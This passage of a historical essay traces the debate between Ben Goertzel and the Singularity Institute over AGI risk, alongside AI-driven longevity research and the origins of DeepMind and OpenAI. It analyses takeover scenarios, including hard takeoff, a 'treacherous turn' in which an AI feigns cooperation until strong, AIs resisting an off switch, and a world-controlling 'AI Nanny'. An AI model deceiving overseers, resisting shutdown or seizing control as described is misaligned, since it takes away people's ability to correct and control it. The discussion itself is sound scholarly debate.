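Other AI-found drugs have had mixed results. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 per cent passed Phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, compared with a lower rate for the industry as a whole. About 40 per cent succeeded in Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, and this was roughly the usual rate. Only ten drugs had got that far, so the comparison is weak, but it fits the lesson of torcetrapib. Programs are now good at designing molecules that behave as intended, but less good at predicting whether this will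 help the patient.

AI has also found drug candidates that target ageing more directly. In 2023 Felix Wong and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise compounds that kill senescent cells, then used the networks to screen more than 800,000 molecules. They identified three strong candidates, one of which reduced the number of senescent cells in the kidneys of old mice. The researchers did not test whether the mice lived longer.

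Results in people have been modest. In 2020, Unity Biotechnology's drug against senescent cells did no better than a placebo for knee arthritis. For nearly a year, the PEARL trial gave 114 people either a placebo or low weekly doses of rapamycin, a drug that lengthens the lives of mice. Rapamycin did not reduce the fat around their organs, the trial's main measure, but women on the higher dose gained muscle and reported less pain. The trial was far too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer. Gefen reports that most longevity work is still in cells, animals or small early human studies, and that much of it targets particular diseases.

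Some of the most impressive recent treatments have little to do with ageing. Steele describes a trial in which 10 of 12 people with type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin injections after receiving lab-grown cells. A treatment like this could keep someone alive long enough to benefit from the next one, so it counts towards escape velocity, but only for people with that disease.

A trial of a drug against ageing has to count deaths from every cause, because someone who avoids a heart attack may die of cancer instead. By a standard statistical formula, researchers need about 630 deaths to have a good chance of detecting a drug that lowers the death rate by a fifth. A group of 3,000 people aged about 70 would take eight or nine years to reach that number. The proposed TAME trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, would also count new cases of major diseases, so it could follow about 3,000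 people for only six years. Its organisers proposed it in 2015 and were still looking for most of the money ten years later.

AI can help choose the drug for such a trial, and perhaps find early signs in the blood that predict who will live longer. Researchers would have to check those signs against actual deaths before relying on them. 24 Канал makes the same point about Kurzweil's forecast, saying that a treatment promising 20 extra years is proven only when people have lived them. Proof for a treatment that arrived in 2032 would come in 2052, when Kurzweil would be 104.

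## The dispute between Goertzel and the Singularity Institute over AI risk, 2006 to 2026

Anyone who expects AI to cure ageing has a reason to want it soon. Ben Goertzel and the Singularity Institute both hoped AI would provide that cure, and they worked together for a few years. By 2010 they disagreed about whether anyone should build AGI before knowing how to make it safe, and Goertzel was still arguing about this in 2026.

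### Colleagues before the quarrel

Eliezer Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's company Webmind in 2000. Goertzel writes in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that Yudkowsky came to persuade the staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself. Goertzel calls this a contradiction, but Yudkowsky could consistently want others to stop while he went on. He was confident until 2002 that he could make an AI safe, and at the time of the visit he thought other people probably couldn't.

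The institute's main public event was the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started at Stanford in 2006. It was held every year until 2012, in the San Francisco area or New York. The first summit included Max More, Drexler and Bostrom, but also Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who thought technology had gone far enough. Goertzel spoke at every summit from 2007 to 2010 and praised the institute for inviting people who disagreed with it.

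The institute's founder had stopped building AGI for safety reasons, but in 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company Novamente provided the first money for OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project. Goertzel became the institute's director of research, but he explains in an October 2010 essay on the website of IEET, a transhumanist think tank, that OpenCog was the only research he directed there. After its leadership changed, the institute lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser.

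### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel wrote the essay because readers of his blog had attacked OpenCog. Several hoped the project would fail because they thought it would kill everyone if it succeeded. One compared building an AGI without being certain of its safety to committing the Holocaust.

He called the belief behind these comments the institute's "Scary Idea". It holds that advanced AGI is highly likely to end the human race unless its builders start from a design that they can prove is safe. Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, and he objected only to "highly likely". He had looked for a clear argument and found none, so he put one together from four premises:

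1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may quickly lose them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it.
4. A hard takeoff from any design that is not provably friendly will probably produce an AI with no respect for people's right to exist.

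Goertzel found the first premise plausible but was not convinced, because he thought enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. When LessWrong readers debated the essay, one pointed to psychopaths, who can be clever without empathy, and another asked how much empathy people feel for bacteria. These examples show that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, but Goertzel had only suggested that the two might be linked. In later debates he used his stronger answer, that nobody plans to build a random mind.

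Goertzel rejected the second premise because human values have survived despite changing throughout history and taking many forms. One LessWrong reader thought he had misunderstood the problem. The reader worried more that programmers would fail to give an AI human values, and would settle for crude substitutes, than that the AI would drift away from them. Goertzel's historical argument doesn't address that worry, because the people whose values changed were all human. He partly shared the worry, calling human values "nebulous and fuzzy", and thought an AI would have to learn them by living with people because nobody could write them down precisely.

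On the third premise, Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate its probability. He considered one very unlikely until an AGI had clearly shown the intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress up to that level to be fairly gradual. This gradual progress would give people some warning but would not help them control what came next.

He had no strong opinion on the fourth premise. He suspected the outcome would depend on features of the AGI that researchers could discover only by experimenting with early systems.

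These answers weaken the case for near-certain doom, but the risk could still be large. If a hard takeoff has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and an AI that takes off has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, the combined risk is 81 per cent, which fits the Scary Idea. If both figures are 30 per cent, the risk is 9 per cent. That is no longer "highly likely", but few people would board an aeroplane with a 9 per cent chance of crashing. Goertzel had shown that the institute's supporters were overconfident, but to show that it was reasonable to continue, he also needed a reason to think that the risk was small or that stopping was worse.

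### Proof, experiment and "my grandma"

Goertzel's case against stopping began with doubts that an AGI could be proved safe. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions about how the world works, and physicists sometimes revise those assumptions. Nobody knows how to define "safe" or "friendly" as a goal precise enough to use in a proof. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might provably keep its original goals, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

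Some LessWrong readers agreed that a complete proof was out of reach. One argued that there are many options between waiting for a proof and hoping for the best, and that researchers should at least move towards proof. By 2024 Goertzel had become more hostile to the idea and published a post titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept".

In 2010 Goertzel wanted researchers to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters, household robots and assistants for scientists. The researchers would study how these systems thought and how ethically they behaved, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build a limited AI to watch over everyone.

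One LessWrong reader compared this plan to ordinary software development. Untested code nearly always has faults, which programmers find by running it. But nobody can safely test how an AI behaves when it is powerful enough to kill everyone. Goertzel's early systems could reveal many other faults, and his plan is clearly better than building a superhuman AI without first studying simpler ones. Still, the plan depends on lessons from weak systems remaining true of strong ones.

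Near the end of the essay, Goertzel reversed the Holocaust comparison. He wrote that anyone who avoids building beneficial AGI because of speculative dangers is "killing my grandma", because AGI would surely help to cure diseases and greatly extend human life. He meant the argument seriously, though he phrased the slogan as a joke. He also thought that people might not survive nanotechnology and engineered diseases without AGI's help.

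Yudkowsky had given much the same two reasons for haste in 2000, but by 2010 he feared that AI itself would kill everyone. That changes the argument, which depends on the AGI being "beneficial." Each year of delay means the deaths of people a beneficial AGI would have saved, but if the AGI turns out badly, everyone dies, including Goertzel's grandmother. Goertzel identifies a real harm of caution, but his argument doesn't determine how much caution is justified despite that harm.

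Goertzel also worried that malicious people might take early AGI and hurriedly build a superhuman version that did harm "of its own volition". He presented this as different from the Scary Idea, but a LessWrong reader had always considered it part of the same fear. The reader had a point, because a careless builder with good intentions could make the same kind of machine.

### The 2012 dialogue

Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined the institute in 2011 and become its executive director, exchanged letters with Goertzel from January to March 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts with what they agree on. Both think that involuntary death is bad and that the right technology can prevent it. They also agree that people can enhance themselves by merging with technology, and that humanity is unlikely to stop technological progress voluntarily. They think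 AGI will probably come this century and could either destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happens to it.

Few people outside their circle would have accepted that list in 2012. The two men wanted the same future but disagreed about how to reach it alive.

Much of the dialogue concerns an imaginary superintelligence whose goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser expected such a machine to keep its goal. He relied on a 2008 argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that an AI will generally try to protect its goals, since it is less likely to achieve a goal it has stopped pursuing.

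Goertzel doubted that such a machine could exist. He thought that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so real minds would also depend on processes that no goal fully controls, and their goals could shift with experience. He called the Mickey Mouse goal "stupid" and out of harmony with the cosmos. When Muehlhauser asked what this meant, Goertzel said that, roughly, a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with that goal if it could revise its main goals while interacting freely with the world.

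The test turns a vague feeling into a prediction, but Goertzel admitted he had no rigorous argument for it. Even if he was right, a mind that gave up its Mickey Mouse goal would not necessarily start caring about people. If goals drift, a kind AI might also lose its kindness.

One reader of the dialogue suggested that people at the institute pictured a program that carries out its instructions literally, whereas Goertzel pictured something closer to a person. This difference explains much of their frustration with each other. Each side made reasonable points about the machine it imagined, and in 2012 nobody knew which kind would come first.

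Goertzel had a stronger case when he complained about the institute's evidence. He recalled that Anna Salamon, one of its researchers, had told his students at Rutgers University in 2010 that a superhuman AGI built without a theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a random mind would not be friendly. He answered that people would choose a mind's goals and design, raise it with care and make it part of society. By his account, she then claimed only that the risk was above zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

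Goertzel asked the institute to withdraw the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied that many people at the institute held the view, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to work through the reasoning and publish whatever he concluded. Goertzel said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

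The concession was important because the institute had existed for almost twelve years and presented itself as devoted to rationality. But an unpublished argument isn't necessarily a bad one. A reader commented that the argument was simple: a hard takeoff would make an AI immensely powerful, its goals would become fixed, and the results would be horrible unless those goals included everything that matters to people. The argument is clear, but it assumes a hard takeoff and doesn't say how likely a careful builder would be to get the goals wrong.

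### The AI Nanny

Goertzel opposed a halt to AGI research, but he was willing to delay the singularity. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI that would protect people from dangerous technology while they worked out how to make a singularity go well. He developed the idea the following year in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, published in the Journal of Consciousness Studies. The paper takes up Chalmers's suggestion that if no singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or AIs have chosen not to create one.

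The AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge number of robots. Its programmers would give it several goals and restrictions:

- It must not change its goals or rapidly increase its own intelligence.
- It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods.
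- It must prevent technologies that would threaten its work.
- It must avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them.
- It must listen when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.
- It must hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel reasoned that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that people are losing the ability to keep watch. He thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that stays friendly as it makes itself vastly more intelligent. He also thought it would be wrong to restrict technology permanently, so the Nanny would have a time limit.

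The rule about involuntary death explains how Goertzel could support such a long delay a year after the "grandma" passage. If humanity solved the remaining problems after 20 years, it might still have to wait another 180 for the singularity. This did not trouble him, because people would not be dying in the meantime. He objected to any delay before a cure for ageing, because people would die during it.

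Goertzel thought a ban on AI would fail because China and Russia would see an American halt as an opportunity. But he accepted that his proposed Nanny would need either unusual cooperation between the great powers or one group that installed it without asking anyone. He expected cooperation to become easier once leaders understood the dangers. If so, an agreement to pause would become easier too.

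*Nanny AI*, a short summary of the proposal, reports Muehlhauser and Salamon's technical objection that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel replied in the dialogue that a Nanny would not need to redesign itself radically, so its builders could avoid the hardest problem, keeping its goals stable through repeated redesign. That is a real advantage, but the builders would still have to specify the Nanny's goals correctly and make it obey the limits, and a mistake would give a misguided AI control of the world without any takeoff.

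Goertzel admitted that the Nanny might misinterpret even the instruction to listen to criticism. He answered only "Oops" to the objection that someone might discover a fatal flaw after the Nanny was running. He called the scheme "odious" and compared it to government, which he also disliked but thought necessary.

### The reply to Bostrom

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the institute's ideas the careful academic treatment that Goertzel had asked for. In 2010, Goertzel had named Bostrom among the thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea, and a LessWrong reader had asked for evidence of this. In a long review essay, Goertzel (2015) called the book a more rigorous version of the Scary Idea, though he thought its arguments were no stronger than before.

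Goertzel divided the shared outlook of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into six claims and agreed with the first four: superintelligence is possible, machines that improve themselves are a likely route to it, people will find its path hard to predict, and an AI free to modify itself will probably abandon its original goals. He partly agreed with the fifth, that its new goals would have little to do with human values, but doubted the sixth, that this would make human extinction likely. He suggested that the machines might move somewhere people couldn't detect and leave humanity alone. He thought people could no more predict this than ants could predict whether human settlers on a new continent would destroy their colonies.

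This is a reason to be unsure about extinction, but not to think it unlikely. Goertzel also complained that Bostrom moved from "possible" to "quite likely" without enough justification. For example, Bostrom titled a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?", although Goertzel thought its contents supported only the claim that doom was plausible.

Goertzel's main target was the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind's intelligence puts almost no limit on its final goals, so a very clever machine could in principle want nearly anything. He answered that in principle a person's head could spontaneously turn into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves Chairman Mao, but nobody plans for it. He thought the important question was which goals are likely to accompany high intelligence in machines that people actually build and teach.

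Bostrom needed the thesis mainly to refute the belief, which Yudkowsky held until 2002, that a superintelligence would automatically be good. The thesis does refute that belief, but it can't establish that a bad outcome is probable, so Bostrom also argued that a wide range of goals would lead an AI to protect itself and gather resources. Goertzel thought this argument projected animal instincts onto machines and applied mostly to AIs competing with one another. But more energy and materials would also help an AI without rivals achieve most goals, so the argument doesn't depend on competition. Goertzel was right that nobody could say what share of realistic AIs the argument covered.

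Bostrom had also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. Goertzel saw no reason to think this especially likely and suggested studying it in AIs less intelligent than people. Such experiments could expose an AI that deceives clumsily, but they would be less informative about one that deceives well, because it would behave like a friendly AI during the test.

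The review connects the dispute to life extension. Goertzel praised Bostrom for separating what is good for one person from what is good for humanity. Whether a beneficial AGI arrives in 2030 or 2300 may matter little for humanity, but it mattered a great deal to Goertzel, because he expected to be alive in 2030 and could not count on living until 2300. Bostrom addressed the timing question himself in 2026, using a model to weigh the deaths caused by delay against the danger of moving too fast.

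Goertzel and Bostrom also disagreed about who should build AGI. Bostrom imagined an extremely tightly controlled international project, perhaps with its scientists cut off from the outside world. Goertzel considered this elitist and preferred open-source development, where anyone could contribute and inspect the code. He conceded that bad people could use the code to build killer robots. His own Nanny would be even more controlling than Bostrom's project. He granted that it would be a kind of "police state" but thought it could be a compassionate one.

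### "Everyone Dies" and the debate of 2026

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Goertzel replied that October, repeating that people would create "mind children" with some version of human values and an initial purpose of serving at least some humans, rather than pick a mind at random.

He also offered evidence that intelligence and values go together. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and humans extend their compassion more widely than most mammals do. Developers can influence language models' behaviour through training, which he took as a hint that machines can learn values. But mammals evolved to care for their young, so their compassion may come from that instead of from intelligence. The language models are better evidence because they are machines, but training them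 successfully doesn't show that the trained behaviour would last if a model redesigned itself.

One reader of the reply pointed out that Goertzel had overstated the book's claim, which was about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current technologies" and not that beneficial AGI was impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that developers grow neural networks through training instead of designing them piece by piece. This matters for the argument about mind children because, if developers can't choose exactly what training produces, they could have good intentions and still get minds that nobody wanted, even though those minds wouldn't be random.

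Goertzel's system, Hyperon, does not rely on neural networks alone, partly because he wants a machine that can reflect on itself and act morally. He could therefore accept many of the book's claims about current methods and still believe that his own would be safer.

In 2026 Goertzel debated the risk with Liron Shapira, the much more pessimistic host of the podcast Doom Debates. In Shapira's transcript, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel says that beneficial AGI could cure ageing and death and may be the only way to stop humanity from destroying itself. Shapira read him the "grandma" passage from 2010 and found his position much the same. When asked, Goertzel said he would speed up all AI research if he could, partly because he expected his own group to reach AGI before its rivals.

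His views on some of the underlying questions had changed since 2010.

| Question | 2010–2011 | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon would superintelligence follow AGI? | A hard takeoff is possible, but he can't estimate the odds | Probably within years, not decades | Clearly superhuman AI within 6 to 12 months |
| Would an AI keep its original goals? | Yes, if its design inclines it to, as with the Nanny | Probably not, if it can modify itself freely | A compassionate superintelligence probably would |
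| How likely is extinction from AI? | Possible, but nobody has shown it to be likely | "Not that high" | No rational estimate exists; when pressed, he jokes "π percent" |

The change in the first row removes one of Goertzel's main answers to the Scary Idea. If an AGI becomes far more intelligent than people within a year, researchers will have little time to learn from early systems before the dangerous ones arrive.

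Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading". Shapira then separated it into weaker and stronger claims. Goertzel thought a highly intelligent mind with terrible values could probably exist, but he was less sure whether such minds would make up a large share of all possible minds. He thought the important question was which minds people would build, and Shapira agreed. Goertzel therefore accepts the thesis in roughly the form that Bostrom stated it, and his charge of dishonesty is about emphasis.

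He then admitted that he had tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would become compassionate even if it "starts off kind of nasty", but had not quite managed to yet. He did believe he had a fairly rigorous mathematical argument that a well-designed, compassionate superintelligence would probably stay compassionate as it modified itself, partly because a sufficiently powerful mind could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He could not prove the same for an AGI at roughly human level, which lacks the resources to predict its own development as well.

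His proof therefore covers the later stage, which worries him least. He told Shapira that the greatest danger lies between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when governments and companies will try to use AGI for their own ends. Even for the later stage, he has to explain why a growing mind would keep its compassion when he expects it to abandon so many of its other goals.

Shapira asked whether it was hard to make an AI care about people. Goertzel, who has five children, compared it to bringing up a child and said it was "not that hard". Shapira replied that much of children's compassion may be built in. Goertzel agreed that children are born with the capacity for compassion, and said engineers would have to design a similar capacity into an AI before good treatment could bring it out. This makes the comparison less reassuring, because parents don't have to design that capacity.

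Goertzel's current experiments show what he means by learning from early systems. OmegaClaw, an AI agent that combines a language model with a symbolic memory, can rewrite its own code during a conversation. It sometimes misunderstands what its users want, and it has occasionally disabled itself with a bad change, so his team had it test changes on a copy first. This is a sensible lesson of the kind he promised in 2010, but the system is too weak to be dangerous, and his team had not yet added the goals meant to make it compassionate.

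Shapira also asked Goertzel how he would feel about a company that pushed AI past human level without giving it good or bad aims. Goertzel said this would not make him very happy, and that builders should make compassion one of an AI's main goals from the start. He added that most of the industry was not doing this. If he is right about both points, the large companies are on course to build the kind of AGI he worries about, and his optimism depends heavily on his own much smaller project building AGI first.

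## How people and ideas passed into AI companies and AI risk research, 2010 to 2026

The large companies that worry Goertzel grew partly out of the same circles as his own project. One of DeepMind's founders had worked for him, its first big investor also funded the Singularity Institute, and Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's book in the year he helped to start OpenAI. These links are easy to document, but it is much harder to tell how far they changed what the companies did, because people who attend the same conferences or have the same donors can still have different plans.

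### From Webmind to DeepMind

Shane Legg worked at Goertzel's company Webmind, as *Shane Legg*, a biographical article, records. In 2003 he went back to university and took a doctorate under Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist in Switzerland. Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that considers every possible computer program as a description of its surroundings and trusts the shorter ones more. Legg and Hutter used the same idea to define intelligence:

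Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum covers all computable environments, so an agent scores highly if it earns rewards in many of them. Goertzel's earlier definition was similar, but Legg and Hutter turned an agent's goals into a single number to maximise. No computer can calculate K in general, so their definition can't be used as a practical test.

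Legg completed his thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", in 2008 and won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize, according to *Machine super intelligence*, The Lecture List's notice for a talk he gave to the UK Transhumanist Association on 31 October 2009. He ended the talk with a scenario that Wood (2009) describes in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform 10¹⁵ calculations per second, researchers would have powerful learning algorithms, and neuroscientists would largely understand how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then build brain-like AGI, and some would run it on supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop, but nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI.

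Companies did build powerful AI in the early 2020s, though mostly by training networks on text rather than by copying the brain's reward system. Legg was right that no theory of how to make it safe would be ready. He had argued against waiting for one in his 2008 comment to Yudkowsky, and about a year after the talk he co-founded a company to build AGI.

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer, met Legg in 2009 at University College London, where both were doing research. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit of August 2010, mainly to get a minute with Peter Thiel. Other speakers gave talks with titles such as "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies", but Hassabis talked about neuroscience. He thought the brain was too subtle for programmers to describe in rules, and that copying its physical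 wiring would be like mapping every star in the universe. He wanted AI to borrow the brain's general methods, such as replaying experiences during sleep to learn from them. This was closer to Kurzweil's approach than to Goertzel's, but it didn't require a detailed brain scan.

Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) retells a New York Times account of a party at Thiel's house, where Hassabis talked to Thiel about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value in chess but very different strengths. DeepMind raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from Thiel.

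### From the World Transhumanist Association to Oxford

Nick Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and hired Anders Sandberg, a participant in the Extropians' mailing list. The institute made questions from the mailing lists a subject of university research. It closed in 2024, and some of its researchers moved to AI companies.

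Jan Leike, for example, studied under Hutter, worked at Bostrom's institute and then joined DeepMind. In 2017 he published a paper on learning from human preferences with Legg, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others at DeepMind and OpenAI. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A program learned to predict their choices and used the predictions as a reward, and after about 900 comparisons the robot could do a backflip. OpenAI later used the same basic method to turn language models into ChatGPT. This is probably the clearest case of people from AI risk research changing the technology, although they built on others' earlier work.

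The links to OpenAI came more through reading than through employment. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the dangers of AI, and he co-founded OpenAI that December. In 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had helped DeepMind get funded. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted OpenAI to stop, but his account of DeepMind's funding agrees with Hodson's.

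### Who paid

Thiel funded both ageing research and AI work, the two fields linked by the idea that AI would end ageing. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which supported Aubrey de Grey's research, and Forbes (2009) reported that he had given the Singularity Institute more than $100,000. At the 2009 Summit he sat on a panel with de Grey and Yudkowsky. According to The New Atlantis, the moderator asked the panellists when they had first wanted to change the world, and Thiel said that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

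At the same event Thiel said his greatest fear was that the Singularity would take too long, because he thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. His investment in DeepMind is more consistent with that fear than with the institute's warnings. Hodson gives a return of 5,000 per cent for early investors. If that applied to Thiel's whole stake, his £1.4 million became about £70 million when Google bought the company in 2014.

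Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave money to the Singularity Institute and invested in DeepMind. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent, correcting the description people sometimes give of him as one of DeepMind's first backers. In 2021 he led the first large investment in Anthropic.

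Later donors came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. One of its leading grant-makers, Holden Karnofsky, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute in 2012 and advised against funding it. He later changed his mind about how serious the risk from AI was, and in 2017 his foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million. Elon Musk had given $10 million for AI safety research in 2015.

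All these sums are small beside what the companies spent. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, about 200 times what Thiel had put in, and Google covered the loss. The early donors could help start a company, but they could not pay for the computing power or control what happened later. DeepMind's founders tried to keep control. Hodson reports that before the sale, they and Google signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that would put any AGI under an ethics board. The company would not answer his questions about the agreement. Semafor reported in 2026 that DeepMind, once largely autonomous, had moved to the centre of Google's product business.

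### From mailing lists to company documents

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the movement's arguments to readers beyond its mailing lists. He avoided the word "singularity" because he thought it had picked up too many utopian associations. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) notes that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and suggests that the publicity may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding.

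Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Andrew Ng, who had led a neural network project at Google, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees had placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and likened belief in the singularity to the Christian Rapture. But in 2012 he co-founded a centre at Cambridge with Tallinn and others to study existential risk.

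The meaning of **existential risk** narrowed as the term spread. Bostrom's 2002 definition included a peaceful world that never becomes posthuman. In May 2023 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It mentioned only the risk of extinction, so a diplomat could accept it without wanting anyone to become posthuman. Fisher and Severini point out that the United Nations Secretary-General cited it within two weeks as the view of "scientists and experts".

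AI companies now try to measure the **intelligence explosion**, which I. J. Good described in 1965 without setting a threshold that an engineer could check. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI listed AI self-improvement as a danger to track, alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The most serious level of self-improvement includes AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months.

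**Value alignment** grew out of Friendly AI, and its technical problems show the connection. Yudkowsky had wanted a machine that accepts correction, and in 2015 he, Nate Soares and two colleagues asked how to give a goal-seeking machine an off switch. Burden and colleagues explain that the answer depends on how much the machine values being switched off. If it values this too little, it will resist, and if it values this too much, it will behave badly to get someone to press the switch. If it is exactly indifferent, it will take large risks, because it loses nothing if they fail and it is shut down.

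Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, and his colleagues proposed a way round this in 2016. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets the owner decide, the owner will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. This reason disappears if the robot is certain what the owner wants, and it weakens if the owner often makes mistakes.

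This is close to what Yudkowsky proposed in 2001, but Russell's group gave it a form that other academics could test. By 2018, OpenAI's charter used the language of value alignment. In it, the company promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

Researchers who adopted these concepts also took on some of their blind spots. Pueyo (2018) argues in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that Bostrom adopted Yudkowsky's assumption that a superintelligence will be either friendly or hostile, depending on how well its makers specify its goals. This assumption makes the danger a technical problem. Pueyo imagines that engineers have solved it, and that firms run by obedient machines compete in an unregulated market. Firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster,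 so competition favours those that pay the least in wages, dividends and taxes. Eventually the owners lose out as well as the workers, even though every machine has done what it was built to do. The scenario unrealistically removes nearly all political limits on firms, but it identifies a danger that a perfect off switch would not prevent.

### Longer life in the words of AI leaders

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* contains the most detailed promise of longer life from the head of an AI company. He imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and directs people and robots to carry them out. This closely resembles the Artificial Biologist that Goertzel described in 2010.

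Amodei gives a clearer account than Goertzel did of how much such a machine would help. He asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much faster a task goes if the people doing it are cleverer. He rejects the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within days, because cells grow at their own speed, good data is scarce, and trials take time. But he thinks that over half of biology's progress comes from major discoveries made about once a year, usually new tools or techniques, and that clever people could have made many of them sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took about 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. The CRISPR example is less clear than he suggests, because biologists also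 needed data. They worked out what the system did only after they had sequenced the genomes of many bacteria and viruses.

Amodei expects this to double the human lifespan to 150. He calls the figure "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, but he concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths. The difference matters because, under the Gompertz rule, the risk of death rises by 9 per cent with each year of age. Medicine would have to divide the risk at every age by 1.09⁷⁵, or more than 600, to give people of 150 the risk that people of 75 have now. A series of cures for single diseases is unlikely to do that, but treatments that halved the speed of ageing could. Amodei's better evidence is that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent.

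He writes that once people live to 150, they may reach "escape velocity" and live as long as they want, though biology may not allow it. On a fast timetable, all this would happen between 2031 and 2036, a range that includes Kurzweil's date of 2032.

Hassabis talks more about disease than about ageing. He told TIME that AGI might help to cure "maybe all diseases" in ten years or more (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). He told CBS News that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, and that AI might cut drug design time from years to months or weeks (*What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*). Fortune (2025) quotes him promising "much healthier and longer lifespans" and saying that people will begin to colonise the galaxy in 2030. He is more modest about his drug design company, Isomorphic Labs, and told Semafor in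 May 2026 that it aimed to cure "hundreds of diseases".

MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2023) revealed that Altman had personally provided all of the $180 million behind Retro Biosciences, which Fortune (2023) describes as trying to add ten years to healthy human life. The sum is about fifty times what Thiel had pledged to the Methuselah Foundation.

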